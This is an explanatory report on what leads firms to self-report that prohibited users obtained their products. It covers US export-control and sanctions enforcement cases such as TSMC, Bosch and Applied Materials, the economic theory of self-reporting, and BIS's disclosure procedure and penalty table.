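# What Makes Firms Self-Report That Prohibited Users Exploited Their Products

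## What it means to report a prohibited user, and who receives the report

Governments forbid companies to supply some products to some people, firms and states, and companies add their own prohibitions in their terms of sale. A prohibited user is anyone whom the law or those terms exclude. Such users often get the product anyway, through a middleman or under a false name, and the company may well learn of it before any official does. The company then has to decide whether to tell the authorities, and which ones.

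TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, faced that decision in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that US trade rules restrict from receiving goods made with American technology, and found a TSMC chip inside. The chip matched a design TSMC had been making for another Chinese company, Sophgo. The House Select Committee on China called Sophgo Huawei's front company in *Moolenaar* (2026), but Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. TechInsights warned TSMC before publishing its finding, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, as Freifeld reported in *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024).

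### Who receives the report

The notice went to the Commerce Department because that department runs US export controls. If hackers had stolen the chip design instead, TSMC would have had someone else to tell. Five US bodies matter most:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to which buyers. It keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations that can receive controlled items only under licence, and it fines firms that break the rules.
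- The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers economic sanctions. Its lists name people, companies and governments with whom Americans may generally do no business, whether in goods, money or services.
- The Justice Department prosecutes crimes. Its National Security Division (NSD) handles criminal violations of export-control and sanctions law, and in March 2026 it directed companies to bring their own reports of such crimes to it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).
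- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees companies that sell securities to the American public. It cares less about who buys their products than about whether investors hear the truth, which brings in bribes hidden in the accounts and, more recently, serious cyberattacks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. It gathers reports of attacks so that it can warn other likely targets.

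One sale can involve several agencies. In a November 2026 statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company they suspect of violating export controls on chips. Commerce opened the case in 2024, and in June 2025 BIS agents inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead on the criminal investigation.

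### Four positions a firm can be in

The risks of reporting depend on how the prohibited user got the product. The firm may have knowingly sold to that user or been careless. It may have been deceived despite making reasonable checks, or someone may have broken into its systems or product and taken what it would never have sold.

In BIS's view, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, knowingly sold to a prohibited user. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252.5 million settlement of allegations that the company and its Korean subsidiary had sent controlled equipment to a restricted Chinese company without authorisation. Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* reports that BIS had set out the licence requirement in a formal letter in 2020 and concluded that Applied Materials then tried to get round it.

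A careless exporter may misunderstand the law or not know who will receive its goods. Exyte, an engineering group, has a Shanghai company that knew equipment from local Chinese suppliers was going to SMIC, a chipmaker on the Entity List. It didn't realize that a sale between two parties inside China could need an American licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026). The rules count a change of end user within one country as a controlled transfer even if the item never moves, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) explains. Another exporter's screening system missed a restricted company because of a data-entry error, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*. The restricted company was a contractor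 that the exporter's customer had picked to assemble and test the goods. Both exporters reported themselves, and BIS fined both.

Firms and officials disagree most about where carelessness ends and deception begins. TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips, so it cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the policy institute RAND, said in Reuters' *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China. If Heim is right, it hardly matters whether Sophgo lied about the end user, because the chip's design and the customer's address would have been enough reason to refuse the order.

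If a state's hackers copy a firm's source code, or use a flaw in its software to get into its customers' networks, the firm is the victim of a crime and has not made a prohibited sale.

A company can also be in more than one position at once, because its staff don't all know the same things. Between 2018 and 2022 the Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, supplied a Russian missile manufacturer whose owner was under sanctions. Some of the subsidiary's staff allegedly hid the real end user from the company's compliance department, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). OFAC nonetheless found the company reckless because it had missed obvious clues, according to Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026), a blog on sanctions law.

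### Liability with and without fault

US export-control and sanctions law imposes strict liability, meaning a company can owe a civil fine whatever it knew or believed. If a product that needed a licence went to a prohibited user without one, the company that sent it has committed a violation. BIS can fine it for each violation, up to a fixed sum ($364,992 in 2024) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also revoke the company's licences or forbid it to export, as BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) sets out. Because the limit can be twice the transaction's value, Reuters' sources spoke of a possible fine of $1 billion or more for TSMC, which would require at least $500 million of unlawful sales.

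In practice, fault still matters a good deal. Some export rules apply only if the seller knew about the prohibited user, though the regulations define knowledge broadly enough to cover a company that ignored warning signs. Fault also affects the size of the penalty. OFAC treated both recklessness and actual knowledge as aggravating factors against Extreme, meaning facts that raise a penalty or rule out lenient treatment.

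Under strict liability, a maker can be liable even if it was deceived. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has testified that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be committing a violation, according to a letter to him from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Taken at face value, that includes a chipmaker that the front company fooled.

To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which means roughly that it knew its conduct was unlawful. Wilful export violations carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026).

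Carelessness alone does not make a firm criminally liable, but US courts will generally hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. A company can therefore face prosecution for a crime that an employee hid from it. At the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit research organisation, an employee named Soong used an intermediary to conceal an illegal export and later fabricated evidence that he had checked the buyer. The association reported him and cooperated, and prosecutors charged him but not his employer, according to the Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association*.

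Civil and criminal cases run separately, so the end of one does not settle the other. In June 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the German engineering group Bosch, which had reported unlicensed exports of sensors to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS brought a parallel civil enforcement action (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Confessions and complaints

A voluntary self-disclosure (VSD) is a firm's report of its own possible violation to an enforcement agency, made before the agency learns of it and without a legal duty to report. BIS encourages VSDs from parties that may have violated its regulations. A firm that sold knowingly or carelessly has a violation to confess, and a firm that a front company deceived sometimes does too, because strict liability can turn an honest mistake into a violation. In return, the agency offers a smaller fine or a decision not to prosecute.

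A report of a cyberattack usually comes from a victim and resembles a complaint. The victim has often committed no violation, so an agency has no penalty to reduce in exchange for the report. The agency can offer help instead, or legislators can make reporting compulsory. The victim may still have reasons to keep quiet, since customers may sue and a regulator may ask why its defences were so weak.

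AI developers fit neither description well. Misuse, meaning a person's harmful or forbidden use of an AI model, usually breaks the developer's terms of service, which are a contract. If a paying customer uses a model to write fraudulent emails, the customer has broken that contract and probably the criminal law, but the developer may have broken no law. The developer is not exactly a victim either, because its product worked and someone else suffered the harm.

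There are exceptions. Sanctions cover services as well as goods, so a developer that sells access to someone on an OFAC list may violate them even if the customer lied about their identity. Export controls are also moving closer to the AI business. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, in order to stop companies headquartered in China and certain other countries from renting computing power that they cannot buy. But these controls cover access to chips, so they don't apply to a fraudster with an ordinary subscription to a finished model.

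A firm owes no fine for misuse of that kind, so a promised discount on fines is worth nothing to it. BIS also rewards firms for information about other people's violations, but that reward is a reduced penalty too. A tip that leads to enforcement counts as exceptional cooperation when BIS sets a penalty, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024). A firm that owes no penalty has no use for the credit.

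Most of the evidence on self-reporting comes from firms that had broken the law and wanted to limit the consequences. It is unclear whether any of it applies to AI developers that have broken no law. If it does, the useful part may be the evidence on legal duties to report, or on promises about how agencies can use what a firm tells them, and probably not the evidence on penalty discounts.

### Voluntary, mandatory and public reports

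"Voluntary" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech, and agencies define it differently. Extreme told NSD about its Russian sales in October 2022, days before a journalist's article on them appeared. The Justice Department ruled that this was too late to qualify for a declination, a decision not to charge a firm that could have been charged. OFAC still recorded the violations as voluntarily self-disclosed.

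OFAC's own test contains a trap. Some third parties, such as a bank that blocks a payment, must report what they have stopped. If one does, the firm's own notice about the same transaction no longer counts as voluntary, even if the firm had no idea that the other report existed, under OFAC's *31 CFR Pt. 501, App. A* (2017). A firm can also lose the race to the government itself. Commerce says that it spotted the suspicious activity around Megaspeed through its own monitoring, and it asked the chip designer Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A VSD about those sales after that date would have come too late. (The two departments accused Nvidia of nothing in their statement.)

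A mandatory report, such as the bank's notice, is one that the law requires whether or not the firm has done anything wrong. In 2022 Congress directed CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and in 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose attacks that would matter to investors.

Some reports are neither purely voluntary nor strictly required. BIS cannot compel a VSD, but since 2024 it has treated a firm's deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as an aggravating factor. An agency can also make reporting a condition of a permission. Under its November 2026 rule, BIS requires a licence to export advanced chips to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion, but waives it for companies with American headquarters or an American parent that meet certain reporting requirements.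 Such a condition gives even a firm with a clean record a reason to report, because the firm wants the permission.

Telling an agency is also different from telling the public. TSMC notified the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024, and the press reported it within about two weeks. TSMC then mentioned the matter to investors in its annual report for that year, without naming Huawei or Sophgo.

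Agencies usually keep quiet about open cases, and the joint statement on Megaspeed was a deliberate exception. Investigators may want a prohibited user to keep buying while they trace the people behind it. BIS argues that when a firm hides a serious violation, the government loses the chance to limit the damage in ways the firm could not. Publication reaches people the agency may never call, such as another manufacturer about to accept an order from the same front company, but it also reaches the prohibited user, who can then change names and start again. It usually costs the firm more than reporting only to an agency, since customers and plaintiffs' lawyers read it too. Several AI developers nonetheless publish accounts of misuse on their own schedule, which they can do without reporting any user to an agency.

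## Weighing a report against silence

A firm that finds a prohibited user among its customers can tell the authorities or keep quiet and hope they never find out. Economists treat this as a choice between a certain fine, usually a reduced one, and the risk of the full fine if the authorities learn of the sale some other way. Nearly everything in the theory depends on the chance of being caught this way, called the detection probability.

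The theory grew out of work on crime and pollution. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that catching every offender costs more than it is worth, so a government does better to catch some of them and fine those heavily. An offender who thinks ahead will compare the gain from the offence with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of detection. Becker's model did not let offenders turn themselves in, and economists began to study that option in the early 1990s. Arun Malik analysed it for polluting firms in 1993, and Kaplow and Shavell independently worked out a more general version in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994).

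### Why a reporter can pay less

Suppose the fine for an unlicensed sale is $10 million and the detection probability is 30%. The expected fine is $3 million, so a firm that would earn $4 million from the sale goes ahead and a firm that would earn $2 million doesn't. Suppose the agency then promises that any firm that reports its own sale will pay only $3 million. Breaking the law still costs $3 million on average, so the same firms do it. But they no longer have a reason to hide the sale, because staying silent costs as much on average as reporting. Kaplow and Shavell proved that, at any level of enforcement, an agency that charges reporters the expected fine gets the same behaviour for less money, as long as reports cost nothing to process.

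Self-reporting reduces the number of inspections an agency has to carry out. If there are 1,000 exporters and the agency inspects 30% of them, it carries out 300 inspections. If 100 of the exporters have broken the law and report it, the agency only needs to inspect 30% of the other 900, which is 270. The saving is small because most of the firms it would have inspected are innocent, and it still has to check them, or nobody would have a reason to report. The saving is much bigger when the authorities already know that somebody did harm and are looking for the culprit, as when a restricted machine turns up in the wrong factory, because one confession ends the search.

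Reports also cost money to process. Suppose an inspection costs $100,000 and collecting a fine costs $20,000. Each violator that reports saves the agency $30,000 on average, because the agency would have inspected 30% of them. But it also has to collect fines from the 70% who would otherwise have got away, which adds $14,000 per violator, so reporting still saves money overall. If collecting a fine cost $50,000, the extra expense would be $35,000 and the agency would do better without the reports. Kaplow and Shavell think costs like these help explain why nobody expects drivers to report their own illegal left turns.

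Reporting also benefits firms that dislike risk. Such a firm will pay somewhat more than $3 million to escape a 30% chance of losing $10 million, so the agency can charge it a little more than $3 million and still get the report.

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added that a polluter that reports can clean up straight away, while one that keeps quiet cleans up only if an authority catches it. This matters when the harm continues after the violation. With a 30% detection probability, 70% of hidden spills would never get cleaned up. How far this advantage applies to prohibited users depends on the product. A supplier can close a remote account or stop sending spare parts, but it can't take back a chip already inside someone else's computer.

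Clean-up costs also lower the fine the agency can charge a firm that reports. A firm that reports always pays for the clean-up, while a silent firm pays only if the agency catches it. Suppose the clean-up costs $2 million, the fine for staying silent is $10 million, and the agency has a 30% chance of catching a silent firm. Silence then has an expected cost of 30% of $12 million, or $3.6 million. Reporting costs $2 million plus the fine, so the firm will report only if the fine for reporting is below $1.6 million.

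### How large the discount should be

A violator who self-reports pays exactly the expected fine if the discount equals the chance of escaping detection. That means a 70% discount when the detection probability is 30%, and a 20% discount when it is 80%. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that the reduction should be large for a suspect who confesses while the police have little evidence and small for one who confesses late. They also thought that real discounts were often too small, given how many silent violators escape punishment.

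A discount can also be too large. If reporters in the example got 90% off, they would pay $1 million, and a sale that earns between $1 million and $3 million would become worth making. If the fine were waived entirely, a firm could sell to anyone, report the sale and keep the profit, which is why agencies that waive the fine usually still demand the profit.

An agency can avoid this trade-off by raising the fine for firms that stay silent without changing the fine for firms that report, which makes breaking the law no cheaper than before. If the fine for a concealed sale rises from $10 million to $15 million while reporters still pay $3 million, silence is the worse choice whenever the chance of detection is above 20%. But the law often caps fines, as it does for BIS, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites research showing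 that more than a third of the organisations convicted of US federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done.

If every firm gets the same discount, one large enough to draw reports from firms that are unlikely to be caught will undercharge firms that are likely to be caught. Suppose one firm's violation has an 80% chance of coming to light and another's has a 20% chance. With a $10 million fine, the agency has to charge no more than $2 million to get a report from the second firm. If it offers everyone the same terms, the first firm also pays $2 million, when it would otherwise have expected to pay $8 million.

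### The firm's own sums

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model leaves out everything a report costs a firm except the fine. Real firms also have to pay lawyers and investigators, and they may lose customers. With those costs included, a firm does better to report when:

reduced fine + other costs of reporting < detection probability × full fine

Take a fine of $10 million, a 50% discount and $1 million of other costs. Reporting costs $6 million. Silence costs $10 million multiplied by the detection probability, so reporting pays only if that probability is above 60%. The agency can lower this threshold by punishing concealment or by giving reporters a bigger discount:

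| Agency's terms | Cost of reporting | Fine if the agency finds out anyway | Reporting pays if detection probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half off for reporters | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |
| Half off, and concealment raises the fine by half | $6 million | $15 million | 40% |
| No fine for reporters | $1 million | $10 million | 10% |

Waiving the fine has by far the largest effect, but it also makes the violation cheapest.

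The other costs matter most when the fine is small. If the full fine is $1 million and the other costs are still $1 million, reporting costs $1.5 million with the fine halved, while silence costs at most $1 million. The firm would keep quiet even if it were certain that the agency would find out. With a $100 million fine, the threshold is 51%. Strictly, the firm should count only the costs that reporting adds. A firm that gets caught also needs lawyers, and if they would cost $1 million too, the 60% threshold falls to about 55%.

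A firm that owes no fine, like most AI developers whose customers misuse a model, saves the $1 million cost of reporting by staying silent, unless the law penalizes silence itself. If the silence has a 10% chance of being discovered, that penalty would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh the cost of reporting.

The relevant probability of detection is the one the firm faces when it decides whether to report. By then it has found the violation, which makes detection more likely because employees know about it and investigators can demand the firm's records. In an example of Arlen and Kraakman's, the government detects an offence 20% of the time when the firm does nothing to look for it, but 80% of the time once the firm has found it. Sometimes detection is nearly certain. TSMC knew in October 2024 that TechInsights was about to publish, so almost any penalty discount for reporting would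 have been worth having.

### The incentive not to look

A firm may prefer not to find a violation if finding it makes the agency more likely to find it too. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. In an example from her later article with Kraakman, a firm is liable for whatever its employees do. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one in five chance of catching each, so the firm can expect to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the government has a one in two chance of catching each, so the firm can expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. So monitoring leaves the firm worse off. A bigger fine doesn't help, because one and a half fines cost more than one whatever their size.

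Monitoring doesn't always backfire. If it had cut the number of offenders to one, the firm would expect to pay only half a fine, and would monitor if doing so were cheap. The result depends on whether monitoring deters more offences than it exposes.

Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings deter some brokers from fraud, but they are also evidence against the firm when others commit it. In the case of Princeton Newport, a trading firm, the government used the firm's trading records and taped calls. An exporter that investigates its customers' customers builds a similar file, including every warning it overlooked.

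Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might discourage firms from monitoring for misconduct, though Arthur Andersen's collapse after its criminal conviction is supposed to frighten other firms into watching their staff.

A firm may also not know whether it is breaking the law. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies firms that have to search for their own violations because the rules are so technical. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas sites. The brewer Coors paid for a review of its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review.

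Suppose, in their model, that a factory is causing $6 million of harm that it could fix for $4 million, and an audit to find the problem would cost $500,000. The authorities have a 30% chance of discovering the harm if the firm has done an audit, because audits leave records, and a 15% chance if it hasn't. The fine is $20 million. A firm that knows about the harm expects to pay 30% of that, or $6 million, so it prefers to spend $4 million on the repair. A firm that hasn't done an audit expects to pay only $3 million, which is less than the $4.5 million an audit and repair would cost. It is therefore better off not doing the audit, even though the audit and repair would cost $1.5 million less than the harm.

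If the fine rose to $40 million for everyone, not looking would cost a firm $6 million, so firms would start to look. But a firm that had looked would expect to pay $12 million for $6 million of harm, and it would spend far too much on repairs to avoid that.

### Getting firms to look and then tell

A discount for disclosure solves the problem in this example. The agency charges $40 million for harm it discovers itself and $6 million for harm the firm reports. A firm that hasn't looked expects to pay $6 million, which is 15% of $40 million. A firm that has looked can repair the harm for $4 million, so the audit is worth its cost. If the repair turned out to be too expensive, the firm would report and pay $6 million, because silence would cost it $12 million on average. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that the discount works here because only a firm that has looked has anything to report.

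Arlen and Kraakman would prefer to reward the search directly, by charging a lower fine to firms that monitor their staff properly, investigate suspicions and report what they find. In their example with the five employees, if each offence does $1 million of harm and monitoring costs $500,000, the lower fine should be $2 million and the fine for any other firm at least $3.5 million. They want even the lower fine to make the firm bear the full cost of the harm its business does. With half of all offences coming to light, $2 million per detected offence averages $1 million per offence.

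This scheme also helps managers make believable threats to report employees who break the law. Once an offence has happened, a report can't prevent it and may only cost the firm money, so employees don't believe the threat. The threat becomes believable if the higher fine makes silence more expensive than reporting.

The drawback is that a court or agency has to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. If one lapse forfeits the whole discount, a firm that expects to fail one duty has little reason to meet the others. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour partial credit for each duty when firms are worried about failing one.

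Another remedy is a use restriction, which bars anyone from using the information in a report against the firm that made it. Arlen and Kraakman thought this would be very attractive if it could work, but they doubted that it could. For it to work, a firm would have to believe that officials would ignore what they had learned, including that an offence had happened, and would build any case against the firm from scratch. This objection seems weaker when a firm reports somebody else's crime, since officials then have less to ignore.

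Pfaff and Sanchirico counted 21 American states that instead passed laws keeping a firm's environmental audits out of legal proceedings. Arlen and Kraakman objected that such a privilege also shields guilty employees.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested two further ways to reward firms for looking for violations, neither of which requires a report. An agency could set the fine according to how it found the violation. Suppose that it finds a revealing document at 70% of the audited firms it catches, but at only 20% of the unaudited ones. It could charge four-thirds of the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't, and both kinds of firm would expect to pay exactly the harm they caused. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the calculation only works with four-thirds.) Or the agency could penalize ignorance by charging extra for any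 harm that the firm would have found worth fixing if it had known about it.

All these remedies need good estimates of how much an audit raises the detection probability. A firm might also report a minor violation in the hope that the agency will then leave it alone and miss a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell would keep inspecting firms that admit to small violations, though less often than firms that admit to nothing, and would stop inspecting only those that admit to the worst. Pfaff and Sanchirico's later paper, *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), supports their concern about minor reports. It found that the violations firms disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's discount policy were typically minor.

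An agency may still want to go easier on firms that police themselves. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) models an agency that inspects such firms less in future. Firms then look for accidental violations more often, and they repair and disclose more of them. But under some reasonable conditions firms substitute self-policing for deliberate compliance, and the environment can end up worse off.

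### Uncertain odds, divided firms and several agencies

The calculation so far assumes that the firm knows its detection probability. Nobody can observe this directly, because hidden violations don't appear in statistics. A firm that estimates it at between 30% and 70% gets a clear answer from a 10% threshold but not from a 60% one. Kaplow and Shavell suggested that some violators keep quiet because they underestimate the odds or the fine, and that others have good reason to think detection is unlikely. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that individuals respond more to a high chance of a small fine than to a small chance of a large one, even when the expected fine is the same. If managers think this way, a huge fine for concealment will produce fewer reports than this calculation implies.

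The calculation also treats the firm as one person. That may be roughly right for an owner-run company, and more than 95% of the firms that US federal courts convicted between 1984 and 1988 were closely held (owned by a few people). This assumption fits a large listed company much less well.

Suppose the detection probability is 80%, so silence costs $8 million and reporting costs $6 million. Reporting saves shareholders $2 million. A sales director who approved the forbidden sale and owns 0.1% of the shares gains $2,000 from reporting but probably loses her job. If the decision is hers, or if she controls what the board hears, the company will keep quiet.

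Arlen and Kraakman accept that managers and shareholders can want different things, but they think this affects how well penalties on firms work more than how the law should design them. They propose adding incentives for individuals, such as liability for supervisors. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 2012) concludes that deterring corporate crime generally requires criminal liability for both the company and the individuals. Individual liability gives the guilty director one more reason to hide the sale, but it can also give her innocent colleagues a reason to speak up, because some laws, such as a 1989 California statute, punish managers who fail to report certain violations.

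Employees can also go to the authorities themselves, and some American laws pay them to do it. The False Claims Act, for example, rewards people who report fraud against the government. The more employees know about a prohibited sale, the more likely the agency is to learn of it. Suppose the agency has a 20% chance of discovering a sale on its own, and each employee who knows about it has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. If two employees know, the detection probability is about 35%. If ten know, it is about 72%, which is above the 60% threshold in the first row of the table. The threat of a tip can therefore push a firm to report. It also strengthens the incentive not to investigate, because a proper internal investigation can raise the number of people who know from two to ten.

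Other companies may also report first, since a distributor or a bank often knows about the same sale. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, studied policies for groups of offenders that base each offender's penalty discount on the order in which they report. Under such a policy, a firm that waits to see whether the agency is getting close may lose the better discount to someone who reports sooner.

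Finally, the calculation assumes that the firm deals with only one agency. Suppose two agencies could each fine the firm $10 million for the same sale. The first waives its fine for firms that report, and the second gives no discount but learns of the report. Reporting costs $11 million, including the $1 million of other costs, and silence costs $20 million multiplied by the detection probability. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if the detection probability is above 55%. That threshold would be 10% if only the first agency were involved, and 30% if the second agency offered half off. Bosch faced a similar situation when the Justice Department declined to prosecute it and BIS brought a civil case over the same exports.

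## Reporting an export-control or sanctions violation

In June 2026 BIS fined Bosch $36,184,680 for selling sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. The sales were worth $72,369,361 (BIS, 2026), so the fine was half their value. That fraction comes from a penalty table that BIS added to its regulations in September 2024. If Bosch had not reported the sales and BIS had discovered them, the same table would have allowed a fine up to four times as large.

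### From the first notice to the outcome

A firm that finds a possible violation first has to judge how serious it is. The regulations treat a violation as significant if it involves at least one aggravating factor, such as recklessness, managers' awareness of the conduct or harm to national security, and as minor or technical if it involves none. BIS's examples of minor or technical violations are an immaterial error in an export filing and records lost in a flood. A firm that isn't sure should assume that the violation is significant. Sales to prohibited users will usually be significant, because BIS considers the restrictions on the recipient when it assesses the harm.

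For a significant violation, the firm notifies BIS's Office of Export Enforcement as soon as possible. A short email is enough if it names a contact person and briefly describes the suspected violations. If a shipment has left without a licence but could still be stopped before it reaches the buyer, BIS wants to be told immediately, by the quickest means available.

The date of this first notice determines whether the disclosure came in time to count as voluntary. Anything else the firm finds during its review gets the same date if the full account arrives on time, so a firm can report before it understands what happened. The Justice Department also rewards early reporting. It treated Bosch's disclosure as timely because Bosch made it while its internal investigation was still running, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

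Once a firm knows that an item was exported unlawfully, it commits a further violation if it keeps dealing with that item, for instance by repairing it. A firm that discloses can ask BIS for permission to continue, although permission doesn't excuse the original violation. A maker with a service contract on a machine in a prohibited user's factory therefore has to abandon the contract, commit a new violation with every repair, or disclose to BIS.

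The full account is due within 180 days. BIS recommends that the firm review the previous five years of exports, and the firm gets no credit for violations that a narrower review misses. The account explains how and when the violations happened, names everyone involved, with their addresses, and lists the goods and their value. The firm attaches invoices, shipping papers and internal memoranda, and an official certifies that everything is true. A false statement is itself a violation. BIS may grant an extension if the firm agrees to pause the limitation period, which is the time BIS has to bring a case. Missing the deadline isn't a violation, but the firm can lose its discount as a result.

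Minor violations have a fast track. The firm sends a shorter account, can combine a quarter's worth of violations in one submission, and usually gets an answer within 60 days, either a letter closing the matter or a warning. BIS set up this track to save its staff for serious cases. When Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, extended the policy in April 2023, he wrote that BIS wanted more reports of violations that could harm national security, not more reports of minor ones, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

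BIS investigates every significant disclosure. It can then close the case, send a warning letter, propose charges and negotiate a settlement, bring formal charges, or refer the case to the Justice Department. A settlement doesn't have to include a fine. BIS can instead ban the firm from exporting and suspend the ban while the firm trains its staff and repairs its compliance programme. Leniency from the Justice Department requires a separate report.

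### When a firm knows who its buyer is

Under the export regulations, a firm knows a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a firm ignores what it has been told or avoids finding out.

BIS also asks whether a firm without actual knowledge had "reason to know", meaning that reasonable checks of readily available information would have revealed the problem. For a company, BIS looks mainly at supervisors and managers. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List and used the alias Central South CAD Center. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists 61 violations in the case, and BIS charged 57 of them under the provision on acting with knowledge of a violation.

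A firm can know who its buyer is and still not know the law, as Exyte's case showed. Integra Technologies, an American semiconductor company, knew that it was shipping to Russia. It missed a new licence requirement because it had no procedure for checking changes in the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS could treat both firms as aware of the conduct because they had the facts about the buyer, but neither had set out to break the law.

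A red flag is a fact that should make a seller suspect a forbidden destination or use. BIS's guidance gives examples, such as a customer who won't say what the product is for, a product that doesn't suit the customer's business, a freight forwarder listed as the final delivery address, or a buyer of a complex machine who turns down installation and training. The seller is supposed to ask questions. If the answers don't settle the doubt, it should hold the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application. Applying for a licence lets a firm report a suspicious buyer before any violation has occurred.

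In 2023 BIS began sending "red flag" letters to American companies, naming customers that customs data showed were still exporting to Russia, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog. A company that receives such a letter can hardly claim ignorance about its next shipment to that customer. It may also be too late to report earlier shipments voluntarily, because BIS already has the customer's name.

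BIS is also interpreting "knowledge" more broadly, which Carlson and Huneke (2025), in *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*, give as one reason to expect tougher enforcement. Under this broader reading, a firm fooled by a front company is less likely to count as deceived.

### The penalty table

BIS calculates a fine by setting a base penalty from the table below and then adjusting it for aggravating and mitigating factors.

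| | Firm disclosed the violation | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the value of the sale | Up to the full value of the sale |
| Egregious | Up to half the statutory maximum | Up to the statutory maximum |

The director of the Office of Export Enforcement decides which cases are egregious, meaning particularly serious, based mostly on wilfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and the harm done. The statutory maximum penalty is still the higher of twice the sale's value and a fixed sum, which had risen to about $374,000 by February 2026, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), the congressional testimony of BIS's current head of enforcement.

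For any sale worth more than about $187,000, the penalty ceiling is therefore half the sale's value for an ordinary violation that the firm discloses, the full value for an ordinary violation that BIS catches or an egregious one that the firm discloses, and twice the value for an egregious violation that BIS catches. Disclosure halves the ceiling, and so does having the violation classed as ordinary rather than egregious.

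Small sales follow a different pattern because of the fixed sum. On a $10,000 sale, disclosure lowers the ceiling from $10,000 to $5,000 in an ordinary case, which wouldn't pay for the lawyers. In an egregious case, it lowers the ceiling from $374,000 to $187,000. Coastal, a California manufacturer, sold about $400,088 worth of cleaning brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). BIS fined it $1.7 million in April 2026, more than four times the value of the brushes. BIS suspended the fine because Coastal couldn't afford it, but required the company to audit its own compliance and share the results, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

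Bosch's fine was the maximum for a non-egregious case that a company discloses. If BIS had found the same sales itself, the maximum would have been $72.4 million, or $144.7 million if it had judged the case egregious. At those maximums, and leaving out legal costs and the risk of prosecution, reporting was cheaper if Bosch thought the chance of discovery was above 50%, or above 25% if silence would have made the case egregious.

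Before September 2024, a firm in an ordinary case paid at most $125,000 for a violation it disclosed and at most $250,000 for one that BIS caught, however large the sale. The rule that made disclosure easier also introduced a new penalty table, which raised the ceiling for a disclosed $100 million sale 400-fold, to $50 million. By the arithmetic of the previous section, the higher penalties give firms more reason to report. If reporting costs $1 million in legal and other expenses, a firm under the old caps would have spent $1.125 million to avoid a fine of at most $250,000. Under the new table it pays $51 million to avoid a possible $100 million fine, so reporting makes sense once the chance of detection passes 51%.

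The 2024 rule also made the final fine harder to predict. The old guidelines gave percentages for some mitigating factors, such as a reduction of up to 25% for a first violation. BIS removed the percentages because firms had come to treat them as entitlements. A firm now knows the ceiling but can't calculate how far below it the fine will fall.

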